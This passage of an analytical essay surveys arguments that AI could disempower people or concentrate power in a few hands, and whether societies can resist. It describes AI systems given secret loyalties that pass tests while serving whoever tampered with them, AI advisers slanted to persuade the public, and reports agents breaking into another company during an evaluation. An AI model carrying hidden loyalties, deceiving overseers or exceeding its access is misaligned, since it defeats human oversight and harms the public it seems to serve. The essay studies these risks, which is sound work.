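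Making firms liable for the damage their AI systems cause could matter more than one would expect from its average cost. In the slower case, a single disaster that halved the AI-led group in its 25th year would wipe out its lead. Firms that faced such a risk would have good reason to pay for human checks. But liability protects human leaders only if they prevent expensive mistakes. If AI systems made fewer mistakes than people did, the same law would favour the AI-led firms.

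Customers could also limit how far AI-led firms displace human-led ones. If they reserved a quarter of all spending for human-led firms, those firms' share of sales could not fall below a quarter. CBS News doubts that they would, and gives the example of an imaginary manufacturer, Hammer Co., whose owner doesn't want to dismiss his workers. A competitor installs robots, most customers buy the cheapest hammer, and he has to do the same or go out of business. People do pay extra for some goods because of how they are made, but they can usually read about that on the label. Few would know whether a person or an AI had approved a delivery price. Customers' preferences would also matter less if their wages fell, because they would then account for a smaller share of spending.

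### If the AI systems are loyal

The main objection to the whole argument is that aligned AI systems would serve their owners and warn them. Suppose Amsel asks Tarn's system whether she should give up her right to overrule it. It replies, correctly, that in three years she would have no practical way to get that right back. People with advisers this honest and far-sighted should not end up in a future that none of them wants.

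But an honest adviser would also tell Amsel that if she keeps her veto and a rival gives his up, Tarn will probably lose its largest customer. Her rival's system gives him the same advice about her. Like Kaczynski's forest kings, each of them loses by holding back alone, although both would be better off if both held back. Amsel knows from the warning what she stands to lose, but she can't avoid the loss on her own. This is why Kulveit and colleagues believe that aligning individual systems is not enough. Each system can do exactly what its owner asks while the economy as a whole drifts away from what people want.

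Still, the objection has some force, because systems that can warn Amsel and her rival can also help them negotiate and check that both keep to the agreement. The paper itself proposes AI delegates to represent people's interests and better tools for collective bargaining. But two hauliers who privately agreed to answer customers slowly might break competition law, so they would probably need a government to impose the rule on everyone. That government would face the same problem with its own rivals abroad.

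Loyal systems might also leave their owners in charge, so that power would pass to a few people rather than to machines. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that ownership is a secure protection. They cite the researcher Beren Millidge's example of England's landed aristocracy, which started from a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. The example shows that owners can lose power, but not that machines can gain it, because the entrepreneurs were people. A separate dispute is whether losing control to a loyal and capable AI system would be bad.

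### How the argument could fail

The argument is about what happens once AI can run organisations better than people who use AI, so it isn't contradicted by the fact that people still run almost every company in 2026. Ball's point about unemployment mainly counts against those who expected the change to come quickly. Rising wages would not settle the matter either, because in a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. The argument needs a clear test because it is compatible with so much good news.

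Researchers could test this argument in an industry with strong competition where AI can already do the managers' work, by comparing firms that let people overrule it with firms that no longer do. If the firms that let people overrule it grew just as fast for ten years or more, without subsidies or legal protection, competition would not be pushing decisions towards AI in the way the argument claims. Researchers would need figures that companies rarely publish. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the proportion of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much money the systems spend unsupervised.

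The claim that institutions serve people because they need people's work requires a different test. Suppose AI came to produce most of a country's income, and the government still changed course when voters told it to, even against the wishes of the AI systems' owners. People would then have kept their influence without being needed for their work. A few years of this in one country might reflect earlier habits, but if it lasted a generation in several countries with less restrained neighboring rivals, the claim would be wrong.

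## The case that a few people will hold power through AI

If AI systems keep obeying their owners, leaders might not lose power. Like Ruth Amsel in the version of Tarn Freight where AI agents obey only her, a president or chief executive could stop depending on people who can refuse an order. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has described two main ways AI could go badly wrong, according to TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'*. People might cede control to AI systems, or one person, company or country might become far more powerful than everyone else.

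### Why rulers have needed other people

Dean Ball set out the premise of this view in *These Parchment Barriers* (2026), an essay he published on OpenAI's website under his own name. Like Kulveit and colleagues, he argues that rulers have always needed people as soldiers, officials and taxpayers. He cites the philosopher David Hume, who thought that rulers had only opinion to support them. In the essay Ball draws on, Hume allowed that a Roman emperor might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but said the emperor still had to persuade his own guards.

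Ball thinks AI could remove each of these needs. Autonomous weapons could replace soldiers and police, software could do most of the bureaucracy's work, and the state could support itself with the output of data centres. People could then lose their influence even if they kept voting. His title comes from James Madison, who doubted that "parchment barriers", or written limits on power, were enough to prevent tyranny.

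The premise is consistent with rulers holding power without everyone's consent. Slaves and conscripts worked under threat, and small minorities have ruled large populations for centuries. But rulers needed people to make those threats, and a ruler who mistreated enough of those enforcers was in danger.

Selectorate theory explains more exactly whom a ruler has to please. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three other political scientists developed it in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate is everyone with a say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the group of supporters the leader needs to stay in office. A leader with $100 million to spend who needs 1,000 supporters can give each of them $100,000. A leader who needs 10 million supporters can give each only $10, and would buy more loyalty with a road or hospital that they all use. The theory therefore predicts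 that leaders with small coalitions will pay off their supporters, and that leaders with large coalitions will provide public services.

Loyal AI systems would shrink the coalition, because a ruler would need fewer generals and officials. But the evidence for the theory is disputed. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that the book's statistical tests had not properly separated the effect of coalition size from that of democracy in general. Dictatorships are also an imperfect guide to how a ruler who needs almost nobody would behave, since even the most isolated dictators have had a staff to keep happy.

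### What people can bargain with

A government's source of income affects whether it gives in to workers' demands. Suppose a government collects 100 units of revenue, 80 of them from people's work. Workers threaten to strike unless they get a concession that would cost the government 20 units. A strike would have a 50% chance of stopping all the revenue from labour. Refusing would therefore cost the government 40 units on average, so it does better to concede.

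Now suppose that AI produces most of the country's income, and people's work brings in only 10 units. The same strike threatens an expected loss of 5, and the government refuses. More determination wouldn't help the strikers, because even a strike certain to succeed would cost the government only 10. The strikers could still win only a concession that cost the government less than 5.

The government's choice depends on three quantities. It concedes when

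*p* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that a strike succeeds, *L* is the revenue at stake and *c* is the cost of the concession. AI could lower *p* before it lowers *L*. If automated policing cut the chance of a successful strike from 50% to 20%, the expected loss in the original example would fall from 40 to 16, and the government would refuse even though it still drew 80 units from labour. People could lose bargaining power while almost all of them still had jobs.

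Governments can lose office as well as revenue. Suppose refusing also carries a 30% chance of losing the next election, and ministers value staying in office at 100 units. This adds 30 to their expected loss from refusing, so they concede even when labour brings in only 10. But the risk of losing an election might matter little to a government whose machines would keep obeying it after a defeat.

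Kulveit used oil states as a comparison, but the evidence for a "resource curse", the tendency of such states to be governed badly, is mixed. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil wealth was associated with less democracy, and suggested that low taxes weaken people's demands for representation. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods, and reported in 2011 that growing reliance on natural resources did not generally make them more authoritarian. Oil states may have differed from their neighbours before anyone found oil.

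A ruler who gets most of his revenue from natural resources, and little from his subjects, may still have reason to spend money on them if they could threaten his rule. Sultan Qaboos of Oman, who took power in 1970 during a rebellion in the south, spent oil revenue on schools, roads and hospitals partly to win over the rebels' supporters.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine named the AI version of the problem in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They argue that once states and companies earn their income from AI, they will lose their incentive to invest in people. AI might be worse than oil in this respect, because an oil state still needs human soldiers and police. But a state can own an oilfield outright, while most income from AI goes first to private companies. A government would need those companies to pay their taxes and supply their systems, so it would still have to bargain with them, though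 not with the public. Software is also easier to copy than oil. If many firms could offer similar AI systems, competition would give customers more of the benefit.

### How a small group could seize power

Losing bargaining power makes people easier to ignore, but it doesn't explain how a few people would take control. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe three risk factors for a coup using AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as strategic planning, weapons development and cyber attack. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects, and that a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

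One risk factor is an AI workforce loyal to a single person, like Amsel's agents. If a country's military systems obeyed the president instead of the law, the president could stage a coup without winning over any officers. Strikes might not help afterwards, because AI systems could do the strikers' jobs. The president could even replace the people who had supported the coup.

AI systems could also have secret loyalties, appearing to serve the public or the law while advancing the interests of whoever had tampered with them. At Tarn Freight, a dispatching program with a secret loyalty might pass every test but secretly steer the best contracts to a haulier its developer owned. Davidson and colleagues think the leaders of AI projects pose the greatest danger of this kind. If AI systems had already replaced most of a developer's staff, its chief executive could order those systems to build a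 hidden loyalty into the next generation without any other person knowing.

The remaining factor is exclusive access. A few officials or executives might have AI systems far better than anyone else's, and use them to gain power until they could stage a coup. Exclusive access would also make secret loyalties harder to find, since outsiders would have to inspect an advanced system with weaker AI.

How likely any of this is depends on much more than the technology. *Extreme power concentration* (2025), an 80,000 Hours profile by Rose Hadshar, one of the coup report's three authors, acknowledges that coups almost never happen in mature democracies. It adds that elsewhere a few battalions have sometimes been enough to carry one out, because they persuaded other forces to stay out of the way. Armies may be slow to deploy fully autonomous weapons, although competition with a rival could hurry them.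 Plotters who suspected that an AI system was misaligned would also have good reason not to rely on it for a coup.

### Slower routes to the same result

Power can become concentrated without a coup. Hadshar describes economic routes in which a company or country becomes so rich that existing institutions can no longer restrain it. In one of these, governments lose their incentive to serve their citizens. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, she described what living through this might be like. Elections continue, and the candidate who promises voters the most material benefits wins. People accept this because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what everyone else hears and believes.

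In a more extreme version, one company or country outgrows the rest of the world combined. Today no company earns as much as 1% of world output. If one reached 1% and then doubled in size every year while the rest of the world grew by 3%, it would account for half of world output after about seven years and 99% after about 14. If it grew by 30% a year instead, it would take almost 20 years to reach half. The company would have to keep its lead throughout, find enough energy and materials, and avoid being taxed, copied or broken up. Hadshar calls these routes quite speculative. Her suggestion that the leader in AI might claim resources in space before anyone else is speculative too.

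She also worries that people may not notice what is happening. AI companies and governments may keep their most capable systems secret, and events may move too fast for anyone without those systems to follow. People may come to rely on AI advisers that favour the companies that built them, perhaps because of an unintended flaw in their training. In a scenario she invented to illustrate this, the president proposes blocking a merger between two AI companies. He drops the proposal after the companies' own systems produce economic models that predict a collapse if he goes ahead, and citizens who ask their AI assistants about the merger hear persuasive arguments for it.

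These routes could reinforce one another, since wealth buys political influence and a confused public is easier to rule. But power might stay widely distributed. The gains from using AI to improve AI might run out quickly, which would let slower developers catch up. Competition could give ordinary people access to excellent systems, including ones that help them organise. And most people who are powerful now would lose out if someone else gained control of everything, so they have a strong interest in preventing it, though they are more likely to stop a plot they can see than thousands of small decisions that each look reasonable.

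If power did become concentrated, it could stay that way much longer than under past dictatorships, because AI systems could go on enforcing a ruler's wishes after his death. Hadshar considers two possible advantages. A single AI developer would have no competitors to race against and might take more care over safety, and a secure ruler might let everyone live in comfort. She doesn't find these arguments very convincing, partly because the struggle to become that ruler would encourage people to take dangerous risks. The ruler could also withdraw any comforts he had granted out of generosity.

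Spreading AI as widely as possible has its own dangers. Ball argues that power is poorly balanced in a society where any malicious person can easily harm thousands of people, and also in one where a single company controls the economy. He wants several centres of power strong enough to check one another, as the founders of the United States did.

### The people who maintain the machines

Rulers who replace their subordinates with AI may come to depend on the people who maintain the AI. The political scientist Seva Gunitsky raises this objection in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen* (2026), which summarises an article he wrote with the security expert Bruce Schneier.

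He begins with the problem that a general capable of winning a dictator's wars is also well placed to mount a coup. Dictators have therefore tended to choose subordinates for their loyalty, which has made their governments less competent. AI seems to offer a way out, by watching subordinates more closely or by doing their jobs. In 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of the federal government's operations within two years.

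Officials can resist being watched, though. A Chinese system called Zero Trust compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began withdrawing it in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored.

A ruler who replaces officials entirely with AI still needs engineers to build, maintain and retrain the systems, and can't judge whether their work is honest. Gunitsky calls these engineers "digital praetorians", after the guards who protected Roman emperors and sometimes sold the throne. During a revolt, they could delay an alert by a few hours or let a camera system fail, and the ruler wouldn't know that they had changed sides. When technology workers began leaving Russia after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the government couldn't tell in advance which of them it would need, so it tried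 to keep them all by offering deferments from conscription and subsidised mortgages.

Many rulers would have to rely on foreigners as well. OpenAI and Oracle, both American companies, are due to operate the Emirates' giant new data centre, so the American government would have some influence over the computers a Gulf monarchy relied on.

This objection is a good argument against one person soon ruling alone, but a weaker one against rule by a few, because a dictator and 50 indispensable engineers are still a very small group. The engineers would have no particular reason to bargain for anyone else. The objection also assumes that AI systems will keep needing human maintenance, but Gunitsky mentions a prominent AI researcher who expects them to become fully autonomous soon.

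### Who controls the AI developers

A few people already have the final say at several of the largest AI companies. According to Meta's 2025 proxy statement, Mark Zuckerberg held about 61% of the shareholder votes, although he owned a much smaller part of the company. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, reported for 2024 that its founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin held just over half of the votes. Both companies have a class of shares that carry ten votes each, and the founders kept most of those when they sold ordinary shares to the public. Selling shares therefore doesn't necessarily spread control, even if millions of people buy them. In February 2026, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, became part of SpaceX, which he also controls.

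OpenAI and Anthropic have tried other arrangements. After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its non-profit foundation held about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%, but the foundation kept the right to appoint the board. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect most of the directors. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without its consent.

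Formal control of a company isn't always enough to run it. In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days because the board couldn't run the company without its staff. The employees protected their leader, so a leader's dependence on other people doesn't always restrain him. But if AI systems had been doing the employees' work, their threat would have mattered much less, and the outcome might have depended on whose instructions the systems followed.

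### Whether governments can stop a company

Votes and share classes would matter less if governments could always overrule the people who hold them. A state can tax a company, break it up or arrest its directors. The East India Company is a hard test of these powers because it became a government itself.

English merchants founded the East India Company in 1600 to trade with Asia. Mukunda writes in *AI компаниите се борят за властта на правителствата*, a Bulgarian reprint of his Bloomberg column, that the company came to mint money, collect taxes, run courts and command an army of about 260,000, roughly twice the size of Britain's. It gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes in 1765 and raised them during the famine of 1769–70, which killed at least a million people. In the 1770s, almost a quarter of MPs held its shares or received payments from it.

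Britain did bring the company under control, despite its wealth, its friends in Parliament and its huge army, but this took most of a century. Parliament imposed the first serious restrictions in 1773, when the company needed a government loan. These came too late for the victims of the famine. In 1784 Parliament gave ministers authority over the company's political affairs, and in 1813 it ended most of the company's trading monopoly with India. After the Indian revolt of 1857, the Government of India Act of 1858 transferred the company's territories and army to the Crown. By then, 93 years had passed since the company took over Bengal's taxes.

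The company also operated thousands of miles from London, and letters could take months to arrive. The US government can reach American AI developers much more easily. In June 2026, as Gunitsky recounts, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic complied by shutting the models off for every customer until the government lifted the order on June 30. This is good evidence that a government can quickly stop a company that obeys the law and needs its permission to do business, but weaker evidence that it can stop one that has hidden what its systems can do.

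*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a post in the newsletter of Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, gives this objection a lot of weight. It estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. Routes that involve only an AI company's leader account for about 8 of those percentage points. The post rates these routes as less likely mainly because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

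Both figures assume that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. If there is a 50% chance that both conditions are met, the chance that they are met and this outcome follows is about 11.5%. The figures are one author's judgement. They combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and the author gives wide ranges around them. The limit of 25 people also excludes cases such as a ruling party with a few hundred powerful members.

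Political leaders play a part in most of the 23%. The post gives the most weight to two scenarios: an autocratic state pulls ahead of democratic ones in AI, or the leader of a democracy teams up with a top AI developer. In either case, the government that was supposed to stop the company is helping to concentrate power. The East India Company's history fits this pattern. When the Crown took over in 1858, power moved from one set of rulers in London to another, and Indians did not gain independence until 1947.

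A company might even restrain a government. Mukunda describes a dispute in which Anthropic refused to let the US defence department use its models to power fully autonomous weapons, which put the company in the position of a general who declines an order. A law that forced AI companies to comply would make it harder for their executives to seize power, but it would also stop one of the few organisations able to refuse the president from doing so. Hadshar warns of the same trade-off in government oversight of AI companies, so safeguards against power grabs would have to restrain officials as well as executives.

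## The case that societies can shape and refuse technologies

People who think societies can shape and refuse technologies argue that customers, workers, regulators and voters have always influenced what inventions became, and that they can influence AI too. Most predictions that AI will displace leaders, or leave a few of them in charge of everything, assume that the public does little to stop it, which this group disputes.

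### The bicycle and the open door

In 1984 the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker set out an approach called the social construction of technology. They argued that technical merit alone doesn't settle a machine's design, because groups want different things from it and so disagree about whether it works. Their best-known example is the bicycle. In the 1870s the usual model seated the rider above a huge front wheel. Athletic young men liked it because it was fast and a little dangerous. Many women and older men thought it unsafe for the same reasons, and long skirts made it almost impossible to ride.

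Makers tried many designs over the next two decades. When the air-filled tyre appeared in 1888, its supporters presented it as a cure for vibration. Racing cyclists didn't mind vibration and laughed at the tyre until riders using it began to beat them. They then adopted it to go faster. By the late 1890s most people had settled on a low bicycle with two wheels of similar size. Cyclists agreed on this design, which now looks obvious, only after changing their minds about what the tyre was for.

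The case is evidence against the idea that technology develops by its own logic. It is weaker evidence that societies can refuse a technology, because none of these groups was trying to get rid of bicycles. The races also helped persuade people, and competition plays a similar role in Dafoe's account of why societies come to resemble one another.

In *War and Technology* (2016), the military historian Alex Roland compares a new technology to an open door (recounted in Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?*, 2026). Inventors open it, but other people decide whether to walk through. Those who want to go through may also pay someone to open it, as governments do when they fund military research. The comparison leaves out what happens to people who stay where they are. Ruth Amsel can decline to let an AI system set Tarn Freight's prices, but once every other haulier uses one, she loses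 customers by declining.

### Jedlička's missing opposition

In a paper published in August 2026, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences' Institute of Philosophy criticises two accounts of gradual decline. One is Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment*. The other, by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, describes smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption building up until society collapses.

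Both accounts contain feedback loops, but Jedlička objects that all of them reinforce the harm. Suppose Tarn's software cuts drivers' pay, which lets the company lower its prices, win more contracts and buy more software that cuts pay further. The cuts could also provoke a strike that forces Tarn to give pay decisions back to a manager. Jedlička calls this negative feedback and thinks leaving it out turns people into onlookers at their own decline.

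Jedlička is a little hard on Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss taxes, regulation and collective bargaining. But they treat these mainly as remedies that someone ought to try, while he is interested in the resistance that the decline itself would provoke. He describes several mechanisms that could redirect the decline.

The first is interpretation, because people respond to what they believe is happening, whether or not they are right. If enough depositors believe that a sound bank is failing, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. Similarly, if workers blame AI for layoffs that bad management caused, the political effect may be much the same as if AI had caused them.

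Beliefs have more effect once people organise. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811–12, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička accepts that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. He thinks workers threatened by AI may be better placed to resist, because many are highly skilled professionals. But AI will also create defenders, including employees and suppliers whose income depends on it. He imagines "AI-loyalists" and "anti-AI radicals" mobilising against each other, with neither side sure to win.

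Lock-in makes early decisions matter more. In 1846 the British Parliament settled a dispute between railway companies over how far apart the rails should be, and later builders had to follow its decision. Developers now choose whether to release a model for anyone to run or keep it on their own servers, and those choices may shape who controls AI for a long time. Lock-in gives people who act early more influence than those who object later, as Hughes's idea of technological momentum also implies.

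Jedlička also expects AI to spread at different speeds under different regimes. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, while the Chinese Communist Party can control both deployment and what people say about it. A loss of human influence might therefore be severe in one place and mild in another. Whether slower regions could keep adopting AI slowly would depend on how much pressure faster regions put on them.

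The remaining mechanisms are psychological. Jedlička cites an experiment in which children formed strong bonds with home robots within days, even though the robots couldn't speak, and turned to them for comfort when separated from their mothers. People who grow attached to AI may defend it politically. Reactance, the urge to recover a threatened freedom, has the opposite effect. A Tarn driver who enjoys chatting to the assistant in his cab might resent it once it starts telling him when he can stop for lunch.

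Jedlička combines these mechanisms in what he calls a "social singularity". A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI advances so sharply that it transforms society. A social singularity happens when people expect that point strongly enough to change how AI is developed, deployed or governed. The social singularity could come first and prevent the technological one, which would make the prediction self-defeating.

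The timing helps his case more than he spells out. If people lose bargaining power as governments and companies stop needing their work, a strike afterward will achieve little. People who act earlier still have work to withdraw, but they must act against a harm that most of them haven't yet felt.

Jedlička admits that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order, and that gradual decline might continue for years before any unrest. He also warns against assuming that societies will correct themselves because they have done so before. He doesn't specify when each mechanism would prevail, so his theory is compatible with almost any outcome. It gives good reason to doubt that decline would be smooth, but not to expect that resistance would succeed.

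### Institutions that set the pace

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rely less on revolt than on the slow pace of adoption. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI to electricity, which took decades to transform society. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station, the gains from electric power still barely showed in productivity figures. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines, reorganise the work and train people differently. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to meet similar delays, because improving a model doesn't change a company's procedures or a profession's rules.

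They accept part of the competitive argument. If a person must approve every decision, they write, either the person starts approving without scrutiny or the company loses to a less careful rival. Amsel faces this problem when she takes two hours to approve a price. But there are many forms of control between approving everything and trusting the system completely. Tarn could let the software quote prices within limits the board sets, stop it automatically if losses passed a threshold, and deny it access to payroll. Auditors could check a sample of its decisions each month. Amsel would still be delegating, as long as people at Tarn understood the system well enough to change its limits.

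The essay also disputes the idea that competition rewards the careless. Steamboat, meatpacking and aviation companies once commonly competed by cutting back on safety, and regulation ended this by making them pay for the harm they caused. Among self-driving car developers, the cautious Waymo did better than Cruise, which lost its licence, and Uber, which had to sell its self-driving unit.

The essay itself gives social media as a counterexample. When a car crashes, people know roughly whom to blame, but researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms do, and regulators have been slow to act. A gradual loss of human authority looks more like the social media case, because no accident marks the day Tarn's managers stop being able to judge the software's advice.

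A more basic disagreement is over whether AI systems will outperform even people who use AI, as they do in Dean Ball's imaginary company. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will not be meaningfully more capable than people working with it, except in a few areas such as chess, where people add almost nothing. If they are right, few companies would gain by removing their leaders. But their essay explicitly leaves out military AI, so it offers little reassurance about generals, who face some of the strongest competitive pressure.

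In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July lecture in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as AI systems that build better versions of themselves. He reported that over about two years the accuracy of AI agents rose dramatically, while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that is right 70% of the time may do the same 70% of tasks correctly every time, or it may fail at random on any task. A company can safely automate work only with the first kind.

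He said that a future in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people would be dystopian even if the systems were aligned, and that preventing it would take policy and politics. His optimism therefore depends on people doing that work. He and Kapoor had made a similar point in May in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which argued that governments can either invest now in resilience, meaning defences spread across society, or be forced later into more burdensome and less effective measures.

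Two writers reached a similar view from the history of environmental politics in a November 2026 essay in the Breakthrough Journal. They have spent much of their careers disputing predictions of ecological catastrophe, and say they have no special expertise in AI. They argue that new risks usually resemble old ones, and that the necessary remedies are more familiar than either alarmists or their critics suppose. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. By the writers' account, the agents had no will of their own and used tactics that training had rewarded, in a poorly secured test with the usual safeguards switched off.

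If AI is a tool, governments can regulate the people who make and use it. But Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires only that companies find people too slow, even if AI has no will of its own. And a president who used obedient AI to stage a coup would be misusing a tool in the way the essay warns about.

### The opposition in 2026

Many Americans want AI to develop more cautiously. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reports a Gallup survey of about 3,100 people, in which 80% of adults wanted the government to keep safety and data-protection rules for AI "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly". In June 2025, the Pew Research Center asked about 5,000 adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more excited, more concerned, or equally both. Half were more concerned and about a tenth more excited, with almost no difference between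 Republicans and Democrats. Gallup's question did mention a trade-off, but slower development is easy to accept for someone who doesn't expect to pay more or lose a job because of it.

People have objected most effectively to data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. In November 2025, amid anger over electricity bills and data centres, Georgia voters removed two members of the state's utility commission, according to AP's *Voters’ Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers Looms* (2025). A year later, voters in ten states considered local restrictions on data centres. Slade, Stockton and colleagues count 44 of 47 measures as passing, with support from 77% of the 265,967 votes cast, in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, published by an outlet that campaigns against big technology companies. The measures drew an average of under 6,000 votes each.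 Twenty-one of the successful measures were in Ohio, and they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules, according to the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026).

The same elections gave Democrats control of Congress. Gina Hinojosa became governor-elect of Texas after calling for a moratorium on new data centres, and Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio after campaigning on voters' unease about them. Elon Musk spent about $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, who lost nearly all the statewide races, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). Because Democrats did well across the country, these results can't show how many votes the issue changed.

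The polls don't settle that either. International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress* (2026) reported an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Yet shortly before the election, HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) reported that, in polls, voters did not rank AI high among the issues that decided their votes. These findings can both be true, since a voter can call something a major factor without putting it above the cost of living, and the exit poll combined AI with data centres, which many people associate with their electricity bills.

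Leading the Future, a network of political action committees whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, opposes state regulation of AI. Its rival, Public First, supports stricter rules and received at least $20 million from Anthropic. The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, and the industry's money helped defeat Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had championed AI safety rules. Both networks then largely withdrew from contested races in the general election. Some of the organised pressure to regulate AI therefore depends on an AI developer, which may not support rules that would make it lose its own position.

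### Changing where, when or what

Restrictions on data centres can change where companies build. After the election, Musk again suggested putting data centres in space, and Google announced a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia. The Cato Institute cites both as signs that construction may move elsewhere, though the Malaysian announcement doesn't show that Google would otherwise have built in Ohio.

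Societies can also delay AI's arrival. Goldman Sachs warned that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the planned expansion in American capacity. Suppose companies had planned to double their capacity in two years by building at a steady rate. If moratoria blocked 45% of the new building and none of it moved, doubling would take about 3.6 years. If half of the blocked projects went elsewhere, it would take about 2.6 years. A delay of seven to 20 months is useful only if people use the time, and the moratoria may be too short to cause even that much delay.

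Neither effect determines how the computers are used. Tarn could put an AI system running in a Malaysian data centre in charge of its drivers, and a township in Ohio would have no say in it.

Opposition has sometimes changed what companies do with AI. In 2023 Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days, and their new contract barred studios from treating AI as a writer or requiring writers to use it. The rule concerns who has authority over the work, and the writers won it while the studios still needed them. On a larger scale, Narayanan and Kapoor note that nuclear power provoked a backlash because its accidents harmed people nearby, and that this severely limited its use in many countries. States instead raced to build nuclear weapons, which protect them against rivals.

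A determinist can accept all of this. Cyclists chose the wheels and Parliament chose the track width, but bicycles and railways spread anyway. Jedlička describes a weaker determinism in which society influences technology but technical momentum matters more. On this view, people can choose details of AI leadership, such as its speed and location, but not its direction.

Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues that the AI industry benefits from the story that technical advance is almost a law of nature. That is a reason for caution when a developer calls something inevitable, but it doesn't refute the claim. Ellul, who had no commercial interest in AI, believed something similar.

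A different weakness of the determinist's reply is that it depends on what counts as a detail. The rule on whether Tarn's software needs a manager's permission to dismiss a driver might be one line in its settings, but it determines who is in charge. If that is a detail, people can choose what matters most. If it is part of the direction, determinists have to show that companies that keep the permission requirement lose to those that drop it. Voters had little chance to express a view on this in November 2026, because the data centre measures were the closest AI came to being directly on the ballot.

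## The dispute over whether AI should be given authority

Whether people can keep authority over AI is a separate question from whether they should. Elon Musk expects AI to be in charge in the long run, according to Wisdom of Crowds' *Remainder Humanism*, but he means his prediction that humans will be "like pet Labradors" as a warning. Expecting people to lose control is no reason to welcome it. Some people do welcome it, and have arguments that don't depend on it being inevitable.

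### The case for handing over

The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award, thinks people should prepare for AI to succeed them. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that nobody can impose a single policy on all of humanity, that researchers will work out how intelligence functions and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power over time. These are predictions, but Sutton also makes a value judgement. He thinks people can choose whether to regard AI systems as their offspring and take pride in them or as strangers and be horrified, and he encourages the first attitude. But parents' pride in their children isn't usually a reason to give those children authority over other people.

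Michael Druggan goes further in an online exchange reproduced in *AI 161 Part 2 Every Debate on AI*. He hopes humans will coexist peacefully with superintelligence, but considers it so valuable that building it is "a risk worth taking". People who value superintelligence mainly for its benefits to humans have little reason to accept that risk.

A more modest argument is that the most competent should decide. Plato compared democracy to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm although none has studied navigation. In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan argues for giving more political power to people who know more. He starts with a jury that convicts a defendant while ignoring the evidence. The jurors have wronged the defendant, he argues, and the state shouldn't enforce their verdict. Brennan concludes that people have a right to competent decisions, made in good faith,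 whenever others hold serious power over them, and he thinks electorates often violate that right. He was writing about human voters, but his principle doesn't require the decision-maker to be human.

The argument for giving AI authority is hardest to resist where mistakes kill people. A critic of the AI industry, writing in the newsletter Obsolete, concedes that if robot surgeons were always better, it could become unethical to let humans operate when a robot was available. Evidence from medicine so far supports a less drastic change. Social Europe's *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship* describes a randomised trial of 70 clinicians in 2026, in which a second opinion from AI raised diagnostic accuracy from 75% to 82%. The doctors kept responsibility, so the improvement did not require giving AI authority. But if AI alone reached 90%, leaving the final decision to doctors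 would mean eight fewer correct diagnoses in every hundred, and anyone who insisted on it would have to justify that to the patients affected.

AI officials might also commit fewer abuses, since software has no relatives to favor and no use for a bribe. The economist Robin Hanson, quoted in thezvi's *AI #191*, warns that powerful people would press the companies that make such systems to slant them. Altering a model that every office uses could corrupt them all at once, whereas bribing a procurement officer corrupts only one.

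### The case against

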